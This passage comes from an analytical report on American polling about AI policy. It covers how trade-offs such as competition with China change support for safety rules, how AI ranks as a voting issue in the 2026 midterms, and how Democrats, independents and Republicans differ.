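RAND's ratings don't quite support its conclusion that the public shares the Trump administration's view of AI as a race the country must win. Respondents never had to compare leadership with anything else, so someone could rate both leadership and safety a 10. In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% would have kept safety rules even if that slowed development. The two groups add up to 159%, so at least 59% must have given both answers.

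A more recent survey suggests that many people are only mildly committed to US leadership in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 43% of adults said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. The first two groups total 77%, close to the RAND and Gallup figures, but almost half of those people chose the "somewhat" answer.

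Pew also found that only 12% thought the United States was ahead of China in AI, while 36% thought China was ahead. This makes answers to questions about giving up America's lead harder to interpret, because many respondents don't believe there is one. They might think that the country has little to lose by slowing down, or that it must not fall further behind.

#### Two goals without an explicit loss

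Fox asked about China in December 2025, in a survey of 1,001 registered voters. The question was what the top priority for US policy on AI development should be. Fox News (2025) gives the options and results as follows:

- "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States" drew 80%.
- "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" drew 19%.

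This is close to the question of what an administration should put first, and the answer was lopsided. But the trade-off is only implied. The first option doesn't require respondents to accept that China would pull ahead, so a voter who believes that careful American companies would still win the race could choose it without giving anything up.

Putting speed first also doesn't mean wanting no rules. Just before this question, Fox asked whom voters trusted most to regulate AI, and 11% answered that it should not be regulated. At least 7% of voters chose rapid advancement after naming a regulator they trusted, even if everyone in that 11% chose it too. Some of them may have named the tech industry itself, the most popular answer at 28%.

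The split in December was the same as in May, 80% to 19%, but the age pattern reversed. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December, voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and older to favor careful development. In May, 66% of voters under 30 put protecting the public ahead of innovation, compared with 88% of those 65 and older. Concern about competition with China may explain the reversal. In Pew's survey, 56% of people 65 and older called US leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. Older voters seem willing to give up some innovation for safety but more reluctant to give up ground to China.

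#### The same voters before and after hearing about China

The most direct evidence of how much the China argument matters comes from a conservative sponsor's poll, which is older than the others. In May 2024, McLaughlin & Associates surveyed 2,000 registered voters online for America's New Majority Project, in partnership with Gingrich360, former House Speaker Newt Gingrich's company. The project published the results in *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat*.

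The pollsters first asked whether people preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that "put limits on its development". Respondents chose limits by 66% to 19%.

Respondents then read that slowing AI development at home could lead to China and the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in the technology. Asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety, 43% chose a Chinese lead and 36% chose rapid development in the United States. Asked how much they trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement limiting AI, 74% said not at all.

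Then they asked the first question again. Limits still won, but by 50% to 33%.

| Preferred policy | Before the China questions | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on AI development | 66% | 50% |
| Development as quickly as possible | 19% | 33% |
| Don't know | 15% | 17% |

The same people answered both times, so a difference between samples can't explain the 16-point drop. The sponsor states in its slides that 14% of Americans changed their opinion, but that figure is the net gain for rapid development. The total who changed their opinion may be higher, since people may have moved in both directions.

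The poll's design probably enlarged the effect in two ways. Respondents heard an argument against limits but none for them, whereas in a real debate someone would reply that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe whichever country built it. Repeating the question after that argument also hints at the answer the pollster wants. But some people stick to their first answer to look consistent, which would have reduced the change. America's New Majority Project concluded only that the threat from China can soften support for restrictions, and that rapid development remains a minority position.

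#### Accepting that China might lead

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reported that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters polled by Change Research in April 2026 preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might cede its lead to China. A March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters produced a similar result when the stated drawback was making American companies less competitive globally. Most voters in that survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

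Swartz paraphrases the questions and gives no percentages. This is a serious limitation because a "majority" could be 51% or 75%. The article shows that more than half of voters chose stricter rules despite the stated trade-off, but not whether the trade-off reduced support.

In May 2026, Politico asked whether people would prioritize making AI safe and well regulated, even if China developed it faster, or developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. POLITICO's *Poll* gives the results only for Trump's 2024 voters. Those who identified with the MAGA movement split evenly.

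Politico asked about the subject again in an online poll that the research company Public First conducted from September 13 to 15. The timing favored caution, because several current and former Anthropic employees had just warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% of the 2,064 American adults surveyed thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico described these three groups, 63% in total, as seeing a real possibility of it.

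Even so, Americans were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries to reduce that risk, according to Politico, as quoted in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026). The question was not about a particular rule. The opposing view was that the country should not fall behind others in AI even if keeping up meant taking risks, according to Irtafax's Ukrainian report on the poll, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

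Politico asked the same questions in Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Majorities in several of the countries found it acceptable to fall behind for the sake of a safer approach, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Americans may be more reluctant because they have more to lose. Most of the leading AI companies are American, while few people expect Germany, for example, to win the AI race.

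The Politico result seems to conflict with Quinnipiac's from the same month, probably because the two polls asked for different concessions. Quinnipiac found that 81% thought safety should take priority over staying ahead in the innovation race, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. But 69% of the same respondents said it was important for the United States to keep competing with China on AI. Quinnipiac's respondents, like Fox's in December, had to rank two goals and could hope to achieve both, whereas Politico's had to say that falling behind would be acceptable in order to choose safety.

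Asking people to rank the goals doesn't always produce a large majority for safety either. In a July 2024 AI Policy Institute poll, safety beat staying ahead of China by only 15 points, though the question was specifically about what Trump should do.

Many people avoid the choice when pollsters let them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults on September 16 to 18, in which most respondents wanted AI development to slow down and most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Both could happen if China slowed down too, which is why some advocates of a slowdown want an international agreement. But the New Majority Project's respondents had little faith that China would keep to such an agreement.

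### Giving up the benefits of more powerful AI

The September Politico poll also included a trade-off that didn't involve other countries. Respondents chose between pausing AI development to reduce the risks, on the grounds that AI is already good enough, and continuing it in the hope of significant benefits. Pausing led by 48% to 31%, and 22% didn't know.

A pause goes much further than mandatory safety standards, so the 48% does not measure support for standards under the same trade-off. Many who rejected a pause would presumably accept testing and security requirements that let development continue. The 31% who wanted to continue do not all support minimal regulation.

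Support for a pause also depends heavily on the alternatives offered. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that has campaigned for a pause, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate halt to advanced AI development until it was proven safe. When Politico set a pause against the benefits of continuing, 48% supported the pause. Quinnipiac offered four speeds, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. Another 47% wanted them to slow down, 14% to continue at the current pace and 5% to speed up. Quinnipiac's respondents were hardly less cautious, since 77% wanted companies to stop or slow down, but most of that group chose the milder option.

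Americans were close to the six-country average on this question. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. Americans are therefore about as willing as Europeans and Canadians to forgo the benefits of better AI, but they seem more reluctant to fall behind.

### How much each cost matters

The table lists the polls that published national percentages for a choice between caution and speed. The first two rows have no stated cost.

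| Cost of choosing safety | Poll | Safety | Speed or no rules | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| None | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 76% | 12% | 11% |
| Slower development | Vigers and Lall (Gallup), 2025 | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Slower development | Demand Progress, September 2025 | 54% | 23% | 23% |
| Slower development | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 86% | 9% | about 5% |
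| Slower innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 80% | 19% | under 1% |
| Lead over China (implied) | Fox News, December 2025 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Lead over China (raised beforehand) | America's New Majority Project, May 2024 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Benefits of further AI progress | The Blaze (Politico), September 2026 | 48% | 31% | 22% |

Mentioning slower development or slower innovation makes little visible difference to support for safety. Support is as high in the Gallup, Quinnipiac and Fox polls as in the two polls that mention no downside. It is lower in the Demand Progress survey, but that survey's mention of more government oversight is a more likely cause than the slowdown, which the Gallup and Quinnipiac questions also mentioned.

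Raising the race with China can shrink the majority for safety, but estimates of the drop vary widely. Fox's question only implied the tradeoff, and its 80% shows no drop. In the New Majority Project's survey, hearing about China lowered support for limits on AI by 16 points. The Politico result implies a larger drop. If Americans were split on falling behind, at most about half chose the safer option, at least 25 points below the 76% of likely voters who put safety first in *Trump and AI* that same week. Change Research still found a majority for stricter rules when it posed a similar tradeoff, so the true effect may well be closer to the New Majority Project's figure.

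These gaps are rough estimates because the polls differ in many ways besides the cost. Politico interviewed adults online, while the baseline surveys covered likely voters, so part of the 25-point gap would probably exist even if both had asked the same question. Fox's interviewers pushed people to choose, which raises the figures for both sides, while about a fifth of Politico's respondents chose "don't know" when asked about a pause. Only the New Majority Project asked the same people the same question before and after mentioning a cost, and its survey is more than two years old.

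Few of these questions mention extreme risks. Gallup asked about protecting "AI safety and data security", and Fox asked about protecting "public interests" or avoiding "potential risks and effects". Politico asked about the destruction of humanity, and its respondents were among the least willing to accept the tradeoff. That is surprising given the size of the danger, but Politico also asked for the largest sacrifices, a halt to development and the possible loss of America's lead. None of the polls paired a catastrophic risk with a modest sacrifice, such as a few months' delay for safety testing, which is closer to what most proposals for mandatory standards would involve.

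## Polls that rate many AI priorities or let people answer in their own words

Some polls ask respondents to rate the importance of several AI policy goals instead of choosing between them. A respondent can then call AI safety, innovation and competition with China all "extremely important". Unlike forced choices, ratings show how many people want more than one goal, but they don't show which goal people would give up if two conflicted.

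### How adults rate the government's goals

In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center asked adults how important various AI goals were for the US government. About 8 in 10 said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About as many said the same of protecting workers. Most adults also gave high ratings to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half rated promoting technological innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China.

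The shares for human control and innovation add up to about 130%, so between 30% and 50% of adults rated both highly. This means at least three in five of the people who valued innovation also wanted the government to keep AI under control. At most about 20% of adults rated innovation highly but not human control. That upper limit is close to the 19% to 24% of likely voters who chose a realistic hands-off policy in the AI Policy Institute's June survey, though these may be different people. Someone who values both goals might still prefer light oversight if they trust companies to control their own systems.

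The human-control item mentions an extreme risk, but hardly anyone would oppose the outcome it describes, and it doesn't specify a policy for achieving it. Respondents who called it extremely important may have been thinking of mandatory testing, more research, or voluntary commitments like the ones Trump and the AI companies signed that month.

Protecting workers scored as high as human control, which makes it harder to claim that the public puts extreme risks first. The two goals call for different policies, because testing every frontier model for dangerous capabilities would not prevent layoffs. A model that is otherwise safe can still replace a clerk. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was lost jobs, including his own, and then mentioned the robots in the *Terminator* films.

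The low rating for competing with China is close to Pew Research Center's June figure for US leadership in AI. Respondents also rated innovation below economic growth, although advocates of minimal regulation usually argue that innovation produces growth. Some respondents may doubt that connection, or expect the gains from AI to go to other people.

AP-NORC also asked about the pace of AI development, which 64% of adults considered too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. It found that 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, found in July that 64% disapproved of his overall performance as president. The disapproval on AI may therefore reflect opinions of Trump more than opinions of any decision on AI.

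A question that didn't mention Trump got a similar result. In May, two-thirds of the 2,064 adults in a YouGov survey for CBS News (2026) thought that US government policy certainly or probably would not make sure AI was used in appropriate ways. Appropriate use covers far more than avoiding catastrophe, and people could give that answer because they expected either too few rules or badly designed ones.

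### Ratings of separate worries

When pollsters ask about harms one at a time, majorities tend to worry about nearly all of them. Reuters/Ipsos surveyed 4,446 adults online in August 2025. According to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025), 77% worried that people could use AI to stir up political chaos, and 71% worried that it would put too many people out of work permanently. About two-thirds worried that people would abandon human relationships for AI companions, and 61% were concerned about the electricity AI needs.

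Only 16 points separate the top and bottom of that list, so it is a weak guide to what people would want an administration to tackle first. Opinion was less one-sided when the poll asked about a rule, so worry about a technology evidently doesn't determine what people think the government should do with it. Some 48% said the government should never use AI to choose the target of a military strike, 24% said it should allow this, and 28% were not sure.

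Reuters/Ipsos asked about jobs again in June 2026, and about half of the 4,531 adults polled feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). That is well below the 71% who had worried about workers in general ten months earlier. The questions differ too much to measure a trend, but people seem more likely to see AI as a danger to the country than to their own household. The same may be true of extreme risks, which few people have experienced.

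### A ranking of the Senate's priorities

Ranking falls between rating and choosing, because respondents can keep every goal but must put them in order. The AI Policy Institute tried this in the June 2024 poll that also tested four approaches to governing AI. It told voters about the priorities in the Senate's AI roadmap, a set of policy goals that a bipartisan group of senators had published the month before, and asked them to rank those priorities. AIPI's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* gives three of the results:

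- Monitoring to keep AI from falling into the hands of adversaries: 67%
- Requiring safety testing and evaluation of powerful AI systems: 63%
- Federal funding for AI research to keep the United States ahead: 30%

The three figures add up to 160%, so they are probably the shares of voters who ranked each item near the top, not first choices. The 4-point gap between the first two is smaller than the poll's 5-point margin of error, so the safest reading is that voters ranked keeping AI from adversaries and testing it for safety about equally, and both well above research funding.

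The issue of foreign rivals came first in this ranking and close to last in AP-NORC's ratings. But as in the Institute's July 2024 poll, foreign rivals can be a reason to restrict AI models as well as to develop them quickly.

The ranking is weaker evidence about minimal regulation because its pro-innovation item was a spending program. Many people who want few rules for companies also dislike subsidies for them, so a voter could rank research funding last and still oppose mandatory testing. In the ranking's favor, senators, not the Institute, wrote the list of priorities.

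### What people raise without prompting

Ratings and rankings have the same limitation as forced choices because the pollster decides what goes on the list. Someone who has never thought about AI escaping human control can still call preventing it extremely important when asked about it. Open-ended questions avoid this problem.

The polling firm Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 adults open-ended questions about AI between March 23 and April 3, 2026, then transcribed their spoken answers and sorted them into categories. In the firm's *FOCUS POLL* (2026), the largest group, 33%, was concerned about AI but had mixed feelings. The most common worries were a lack of regulation, lost jobs, and misinformation and deepfakes eroding the truth.

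Extreme risks came up much less often. A few respondents said that even the people building AI don't seem to feel in control of it. A 52-year-old Ohio man who enjoyed using AI said it could be very dangerous "in the wrong hands". Slingshot's summary doesn't list biological weapons or cyberattacks among the common worries. It reports few counts, so "a few" can't be turned into a percentage, but far fewer people brought up human control themselves than the 8 in 10 who endorsed it as a goal when AP-NORC asked them about it.

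Timing may partly explain this. The interviews took place more than five months before the September warnings from Anthropic employees, and that month the Associated Press was still describing loss of control as an emerging concern. The same questions might well get more such answers now.

It is more surprising that a lack of regulation ranked among the top worries. Respondents raised it without seeing a list of policies, which is some evidence that the majorities for safety rules in other polls don't result only from leading questions. It is less clear what they wanted regulated. Their other common worries were jobs and misinformation, and rules on either would mostly not restrict frontier models.

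Slingshot's respondents leaned against using AI in warfare in general. But when they heard a specific scenario, in which AI processed targeting data in Iran, more supported it than opposed it, and many distinguished AI that analyzes from AI that decides. People who complain that AI is unregulated might similarly divide over a specific bill.

In August 2026, researchers asked 1,000 adults a narrower open question about their views on data centers. They described the answers in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Respondents mentioned environmental damage most often (28%), followed by quality of life (15%). Another 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or its industry, including one person who wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", and 10% mentioned utility bills. So even where AI has become a local political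 fight, most of the reasons people give concern the data centers themselves and the people living near them.

### How AI ranks among voters' issues

Salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. A person can support safety rules by every measure in this section and still not consider them when voting. The AI Policy Institute acknowledged in 2024 that AI was less salient than other topics, and attributed this to the technology's modest impact up to then.

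Two years later, hardly anyone called AI the country's main problem, even though it was still constantly in the news. Every month, Gallup asks Americans to name the most important problem without giving them a list to choose from. In Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), 36% of 1,001 adults named an economic problem, 26% the government or poor leadership, and 9% immigration. Fewer than 0.5% gave an answer in the category closest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology", and that category stayed at or below 1% in the next three readings. A few answers about AI may have been counted in other categories. For example, someone who said that AI was taking people's jobs could have been counted under unemployment, which was at 3%.

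Other open-ended questions produced much the same order. Pew asked voters in July what they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about, and 29% named the economy, 9% government ethics and reform, and 7% immigration, according to the Financial Express' *US midterms 2026* (2026). Ipsos' *Americans’ economic frustrations to loom large in 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that 54% of registered voters mentioned the economy or high prices when describing what influenced their vote.

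But a low score on an open question doesn't prove indifference, because people can care about an issue without considering it the top problem. Only 3% of Gallup's June respondents named healthcare as the top problem. UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* reports that in October, 50% of registered voters called healthcare extremely important to their vote, which tied it with the economy for the highest share.

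AI also did better on ratings, but it still ranked well below the top issues. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found in October that 44% of registered voters considered AI very important to their vote. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, far behind the economy (84%) but close to gun policy (45%) and the size of the federal government (43%). The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) reports that AI and data centers together ranked 10th of 11 in Gallup's October ratings, ahead only of climate change. Cato is a libertarian think tank that favors light regulation, so it has a reason to stress how little AI mattered, but Pew's ranking supports its point.

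The share of people who appear to care about AI as a voting issue depends mostly on how many other issues they can care about at the same time:

| What respondents could say | Poll | Share for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The most important problem facing the country | Gallup, June 2026 | under 0.5% |
| The most important issue in the vote for Congress | New York Times/Siena, October 2026 | under 1% |
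| A "crucial" factor in the vote for Congress | NBC News exit poll, November 2026 | 23% |
| "Very important" to the vote | Pew Research Center, October 2026 | 44% |
| A "crucial" or "major" factor in the vote for Congress | NBC News exit poll, November 2026 | 56% |

The labels differ as well. Pew asked about AI alone, whereas the New York Times/Siena and NBC questions combined it with data centers.

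### Whether AI moved votes in November

After the midterms, the 56% in the last row became the main evidence that AI had helped decide the elections. It combines the 23% of voters who called data centers crucial and the 33% who called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). In the same exit poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

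The 56% is less impressive when AI is compared with other issues. AI ranked last in several of NBC's exit polls, behind concerns such as the cost of living and corruption, according to Cato. Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that more than half of respondents to the AP Voter Poll, a separate survey of midterm voters, called government corruption crucial. That is over twice the share who said the same about AI and data centers.

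It is also hard to tell whether the issue changed anyone's vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says opposition to data centers benefited Democrats, because most opponents voted for them. But opponents made up about three-quarters of the electorate in a year when Democrats won nationally, so most of them would probably have voted Democratic even if the issue had changed no votes. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted predominantly Republican.

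The August survey provides somewhat better evidence. Among people who opposed data centers, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with planning to vote Democratic when the analysis controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographics. But the influence could run in either direction. Many Democratic candidates campaigned against data centers, and some of their supporters may have adopted the position from them. Anger about prices could also have led people both to oppose data centers and to favor Democrats.

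In Texas, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had promised to make the state the center of AI development, then announced a halt to new data center permits as the backlash grew. The Democrat Gina Hinojosa attacked it as a halt "in name only" and won. It is unclear whether voters punished Abbott over data centers or wanted a change for other reasons, in which case his late reversal made no difference.

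Voters had many reasons besides AI for their choices. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that in the AP Voter Poll, which covered about 80,000 people, most voters named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue. About 4 in 10 said they were voting to express opposition to Trump, and CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on him. The surveys of voters give little support to the view of Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute, reported in the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, that the election looked more like a referendum on AI. AI and data centers probably helped Democrats slightly, but nobody has shown by how much.

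The clearest votes on AI-related issues were on 41 local measures to restrict data center construction. Voters sided against the industry in all but one. These measures let people vote on the issue without choosing a party, so they reflect policy preferences more directly than any candidate race. But they dealt with bans, permits and energy limits, and 21 of the 41 were in Ohio. A voter could support one to protect the local water supply without having any view on how the federal government should treat frontier models.

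### Wanting a policy and voting for it

These results are consistent with the large majorities for safety rules in forced-choice polls, because people can support a policy without making it a priority. A member of Congress may respond more to a few voters who would switch sides over an issue than to a large majority who would not. The AI Policy Institute argued in 2024 that strong majorities for regulation gave politicians an incentive to support it, but that follows only if politicians expect to lose votes by not supporting it.

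In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would be most important to voters in the midterms. Only 6% included AI or data centers, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. Some staff may have changed their minds since then because of data centers. Pew found in October that 61% of voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centers near them, while 8% liked such leaders, so backing one is now an obvious risk for a politician. Polls have not found a comparable penalty for opposing safety tests on frontier models.

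Voters who care about AI safety may also not know which party to reward. In Pew's July survey, Daniller and colleagues found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. About 4 in 10 told AP-NORC in September that they trusted neither party to handle AI, and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. These voters could still vote on AI alone in primaries or local ballot measures, but in a general election for Congress many would have seen no candidate whose party they trusted to write the rules.

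## How Democrats, Republicans and independents differ

Most Democrats, Republicans and independents prefer safety rules for advanced AI to having none, and the parties rarely differ by more than 10 points on that basic choice. In the AI Policy Institute's (AIPI) January 2025 survey, 74% of Democrats, 74% of Republicans and 70% of independents chose mandatory standards over no regulation. In June 2026 the figures were 82%, 77% and 74%, according to AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026).

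The Institute changed the order of its columns, which makes these figures easy to misread. The January toplines list Democrats, independents and Republicans, in that order, while AIPI (2026) puts Republicans second and independents last. A reader who assumed the old order would take 74% as the Republican figure for June and conclude that an 8-point gap had opened between the parties. The second column must be Republicans, because 81% of the people in it approved of Trump's job performance.

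Other pollsters have found gaps of about the same size. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 83% of Democrats, 82% of independents and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of innovation in Fox's May poll. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a November 2025 survey of 2,257 likely voters, found that 87% of Democrats, 88% of independents and 82% of Republicans preferred requiring developers to meet minimum national safety standards before releasing new models to letting developers decide for themselves.

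Party differences were larger in an April 2025 poll by political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly. A University of Maryland survey, CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found slightly more support among Republicans, with 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats favoring a government test of AI programs before use.

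| Position | Poll | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Democratic lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standards over no regulation | AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | 74% | 70% | 74% | 0 |
| Strict government regulation | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 66% | – | 54% | 12 |
| Safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup, 2025 | 88% | – | 79% | 9 |
| Government test before use | CISSM, August 2025 | 81% | – | 84% | −3 |
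| Minimum national safety standards | Demand Progress, November 2025 | 87% | 88% | 82% | 5 |
| Protecting the public over innovation | Balara (Fox News), May 2026 | 83% | 82% | 77% | 6 |
| Standards over no regulation | AIPI, June 2026 | 82% | 74% | 77% | 5 |

Eichen and colleagues concluded that the parties were "of one mind" on regulation, which overstates their agreement, since they were 12 points apart. They argued that party identity had no significant effect once they accounted for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. But ideology overlaps heavily with party. If Democrats favor strict regulation because they are liberal, controlling for ideology removes most of the party difference from the statistics even though it still exists among voters. The poll does show that a majority of Republicans supported regulation even when the wording included "strictly".

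Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to think the use of AI was moving too quickly, a view that 6 in 10 registered voters held.

### How big a gap has to be

The 5-point gap in AIPI's June survey could easily be due to chance. The survey's margin of error is 4.2 points, compared with 3.09 for a simple random sample of the same size, probably because of weighting. The design effect is therefore about 1.85, or (4.2/3.09)².

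The survey interviewed 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. If the design effect is the same within each party, the margin for the difference between 82% and 77% is

1.96 × √(1.85 × (0.82 × 0.18/362 + 0.77 × 0.23/339)) ≈ 8.1 points.

The true share could be anywhere from about 3 points higher among Republicans to 13 points higher among Democrats. This margin of about 8 points is smaller than the 10 points for parties that are both near 50%, because shares close to 80% vary less from sample to sample.

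A gap within one survey's margin of error can still be real. Demand Progress found the same 5-point difference with more than twice as many respondents. At least 747 of them were Democrats, and if about as many were Republicans, the margin of error for the difference was a little over 4 points, slightly smaller than the gap. Democrats were also ahead in five of the seven surveys in the table. A real difference of roughly 5 to 10 points on basic safety rules seems more likely than none.

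The results also depend on how a pollster defines partisans. When AIPI sorted its June respondents by their 2024 vote instead of their party, 83% of Kamala Harris's voters and 74% of Trump's chose standards. That 9-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 8 points. Some self-described independents vote reliably for one party, and grouping by vote counts them with that party's other voters.

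### Where the parties separate

The June survey included several other questions about safety rules, and the party gap on them ranged from 17 points in one direction to 9 points in the other. The margins below use the same calculation.

| Option preferred or supported | Democrats | Republicans | Democratic lead | Margin for the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary ban over no regulation | 73% | 56% | 17 | 10 |
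| AI safety review over AI opportunity | 74% | 62% | 12 | 9 |
| Formal safety review over light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% | 12 | 9 |
| Required review over voluntary review | 70% | 62% | 8 | 10 |
| Government-led standards over company-led | 67% | 61% | 6 | 10 |
| Standards over no regulation | 82% | 77% | 5 | 8 |
| Bill requiring safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | 0 | 9 |
| Formal review under a White House order | 64% | 66% | −2 | 10 |
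| The government's existing tests with companies | 56% | 65% | −9 | 10 |

Only the top three gaps exceed their margins of error. With nine comparisons, one could do so by chance, but three in the same direction are unlikely to be chance. In two of them, the hands-off option came with a familiar argument, either helping American companies or avoiding red tape. The third offered only two extremes, a ban or no regulation, and 24% of Republicans chose no regulation, compared with 11% of Democrats. Republicans seem more open to a light approach when someone argues for it. Even so, more than 6 in 10 of them chose the safety option in every row except the ban.

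Independents were as keen on rules as Democrats in Fox's and Demand Progress's surveys. In AIPI's, they were closer to Republicans on who should be in charge, with 57% choosing government-led standards and 63% choosing formal review over light-touch oversight. Independents were also more often undecided on most questions, which lowers the share choosing either side.

Pollsters define "independent" differently. AIPI counts everyone who doesn't identify with a party as independent, though 29% of this group leaned toward the Democrats and 33% toward the Republicans. Pew Research Center and the Annenberg Public Policy Center count people who lean toward a party as partisans, which leaves a much smaller group of independents with weaker ties to either party.

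The parties disagree more clearly about working with other countries. In Fox's May poll, 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with others on AI regulation, and 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently. The parties have long disagreed about international cooperation in foreign policy, and would probably divide over it on most subjects.

### AI compared with other business regulation

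Republicans support AI rules even though they usually object to business regulation. The Demand Progress survey asked people whether they worried more that the government would regulate AI too much or not enough, and then asked the same about business in general.

| More worried that the government will... | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not regulate AI enough | 71% | 71% | 62% | 9 |
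| regulate AI too much | 20% | 20% | 24% | 4 |
| not regulate business enough | 65% | 47% | 25% | 40 |
| regulate business too much | 27% | 43% | 61% | 34 |

The party gap is smaller on the AI question than on the business question, at 9 points against 40 for "not enough" and 4 against 34 for "too much". The published toplines list "not enough" first for AI but "too much" first for business, so comparing the first answer listed for each question gives gaps of 9 and 34 points for two different answers.

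Among Republicans, 61% worried about too much regulation of business and 62% about too little regulation of AI, so at least 23% must have held both views. Distrust of the industry is one likely reason. In the same survey, 58% of Republicans distrusted technology companies to make safety a high enough priority, as did 78% of Democrats.

The question about business came immediately after the one about AI, and some people may have drawn a sharper distinction than they would have if the questions had been further apart. Neither question specifies a type of regulation, so a Republican who worried about too little AI regulation could have had in mind protection for children or limits on what chatbots may say about politics, rather than frontier models. But 82% of Republicans supported minimum safety standards, which shows that many did want rules for frontier models, though the only alternative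 in that question was leaving the decision to the developer.

### Divisions among Trump's voters

In May 2026, only 13% of Trump's 2024 voters told Politico that the federal government should stay out of regulating AI and let the market decide. About three in four wanted it either to impose strict regulations or to set broad principles for companies to work out. The "broad principles" answer could describe the voluntary accord that Trump signed in September, so the combined figure doesn't measure support for mandatory standards. The 13% is close to the 10% of Trump voters who chose no regulation over standards in AIPI's survey a month later.

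Trump voters divided when Politico asked them to choose between safety and beating China. Those who identified with the MAGA movement split 42% to 42%, while 54% of other Trump voters chose safety. In June, AIPI mentioned foreign competitors in its question but didn't ask respondents to accept falling behind, and Trump voters chose safety review over AI opportunity by 60% to 24%.

MAGA voters were also happier with the administration's record. Among them, 55% thought it had done enough to ensure American leadership in AI, compared with 43% of other Trump voters and 26% of Harris voters. Fewer of them expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created (42%, compared with 51% of other Trump voters). The two groups may differ in how much they trust Trump with AI as well as in how they see the technology. Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters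 weren't persuaded that no regulation was the best outcome, but he thought they wanted moderation and didn't want to shut AI down.

The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants mandatory testing of frontier models, found stronger support among the 750 Republican voters it surveyed from May 8 to 10. Of those voters, 71% said the law should require independent security testing for the most advanced systems, 17% preferred voluntary testing by companies, and 12% wanted no testing standards. The poll also found that 81% would let the government delay a release if national security experts found a serious cyber or biological threat.

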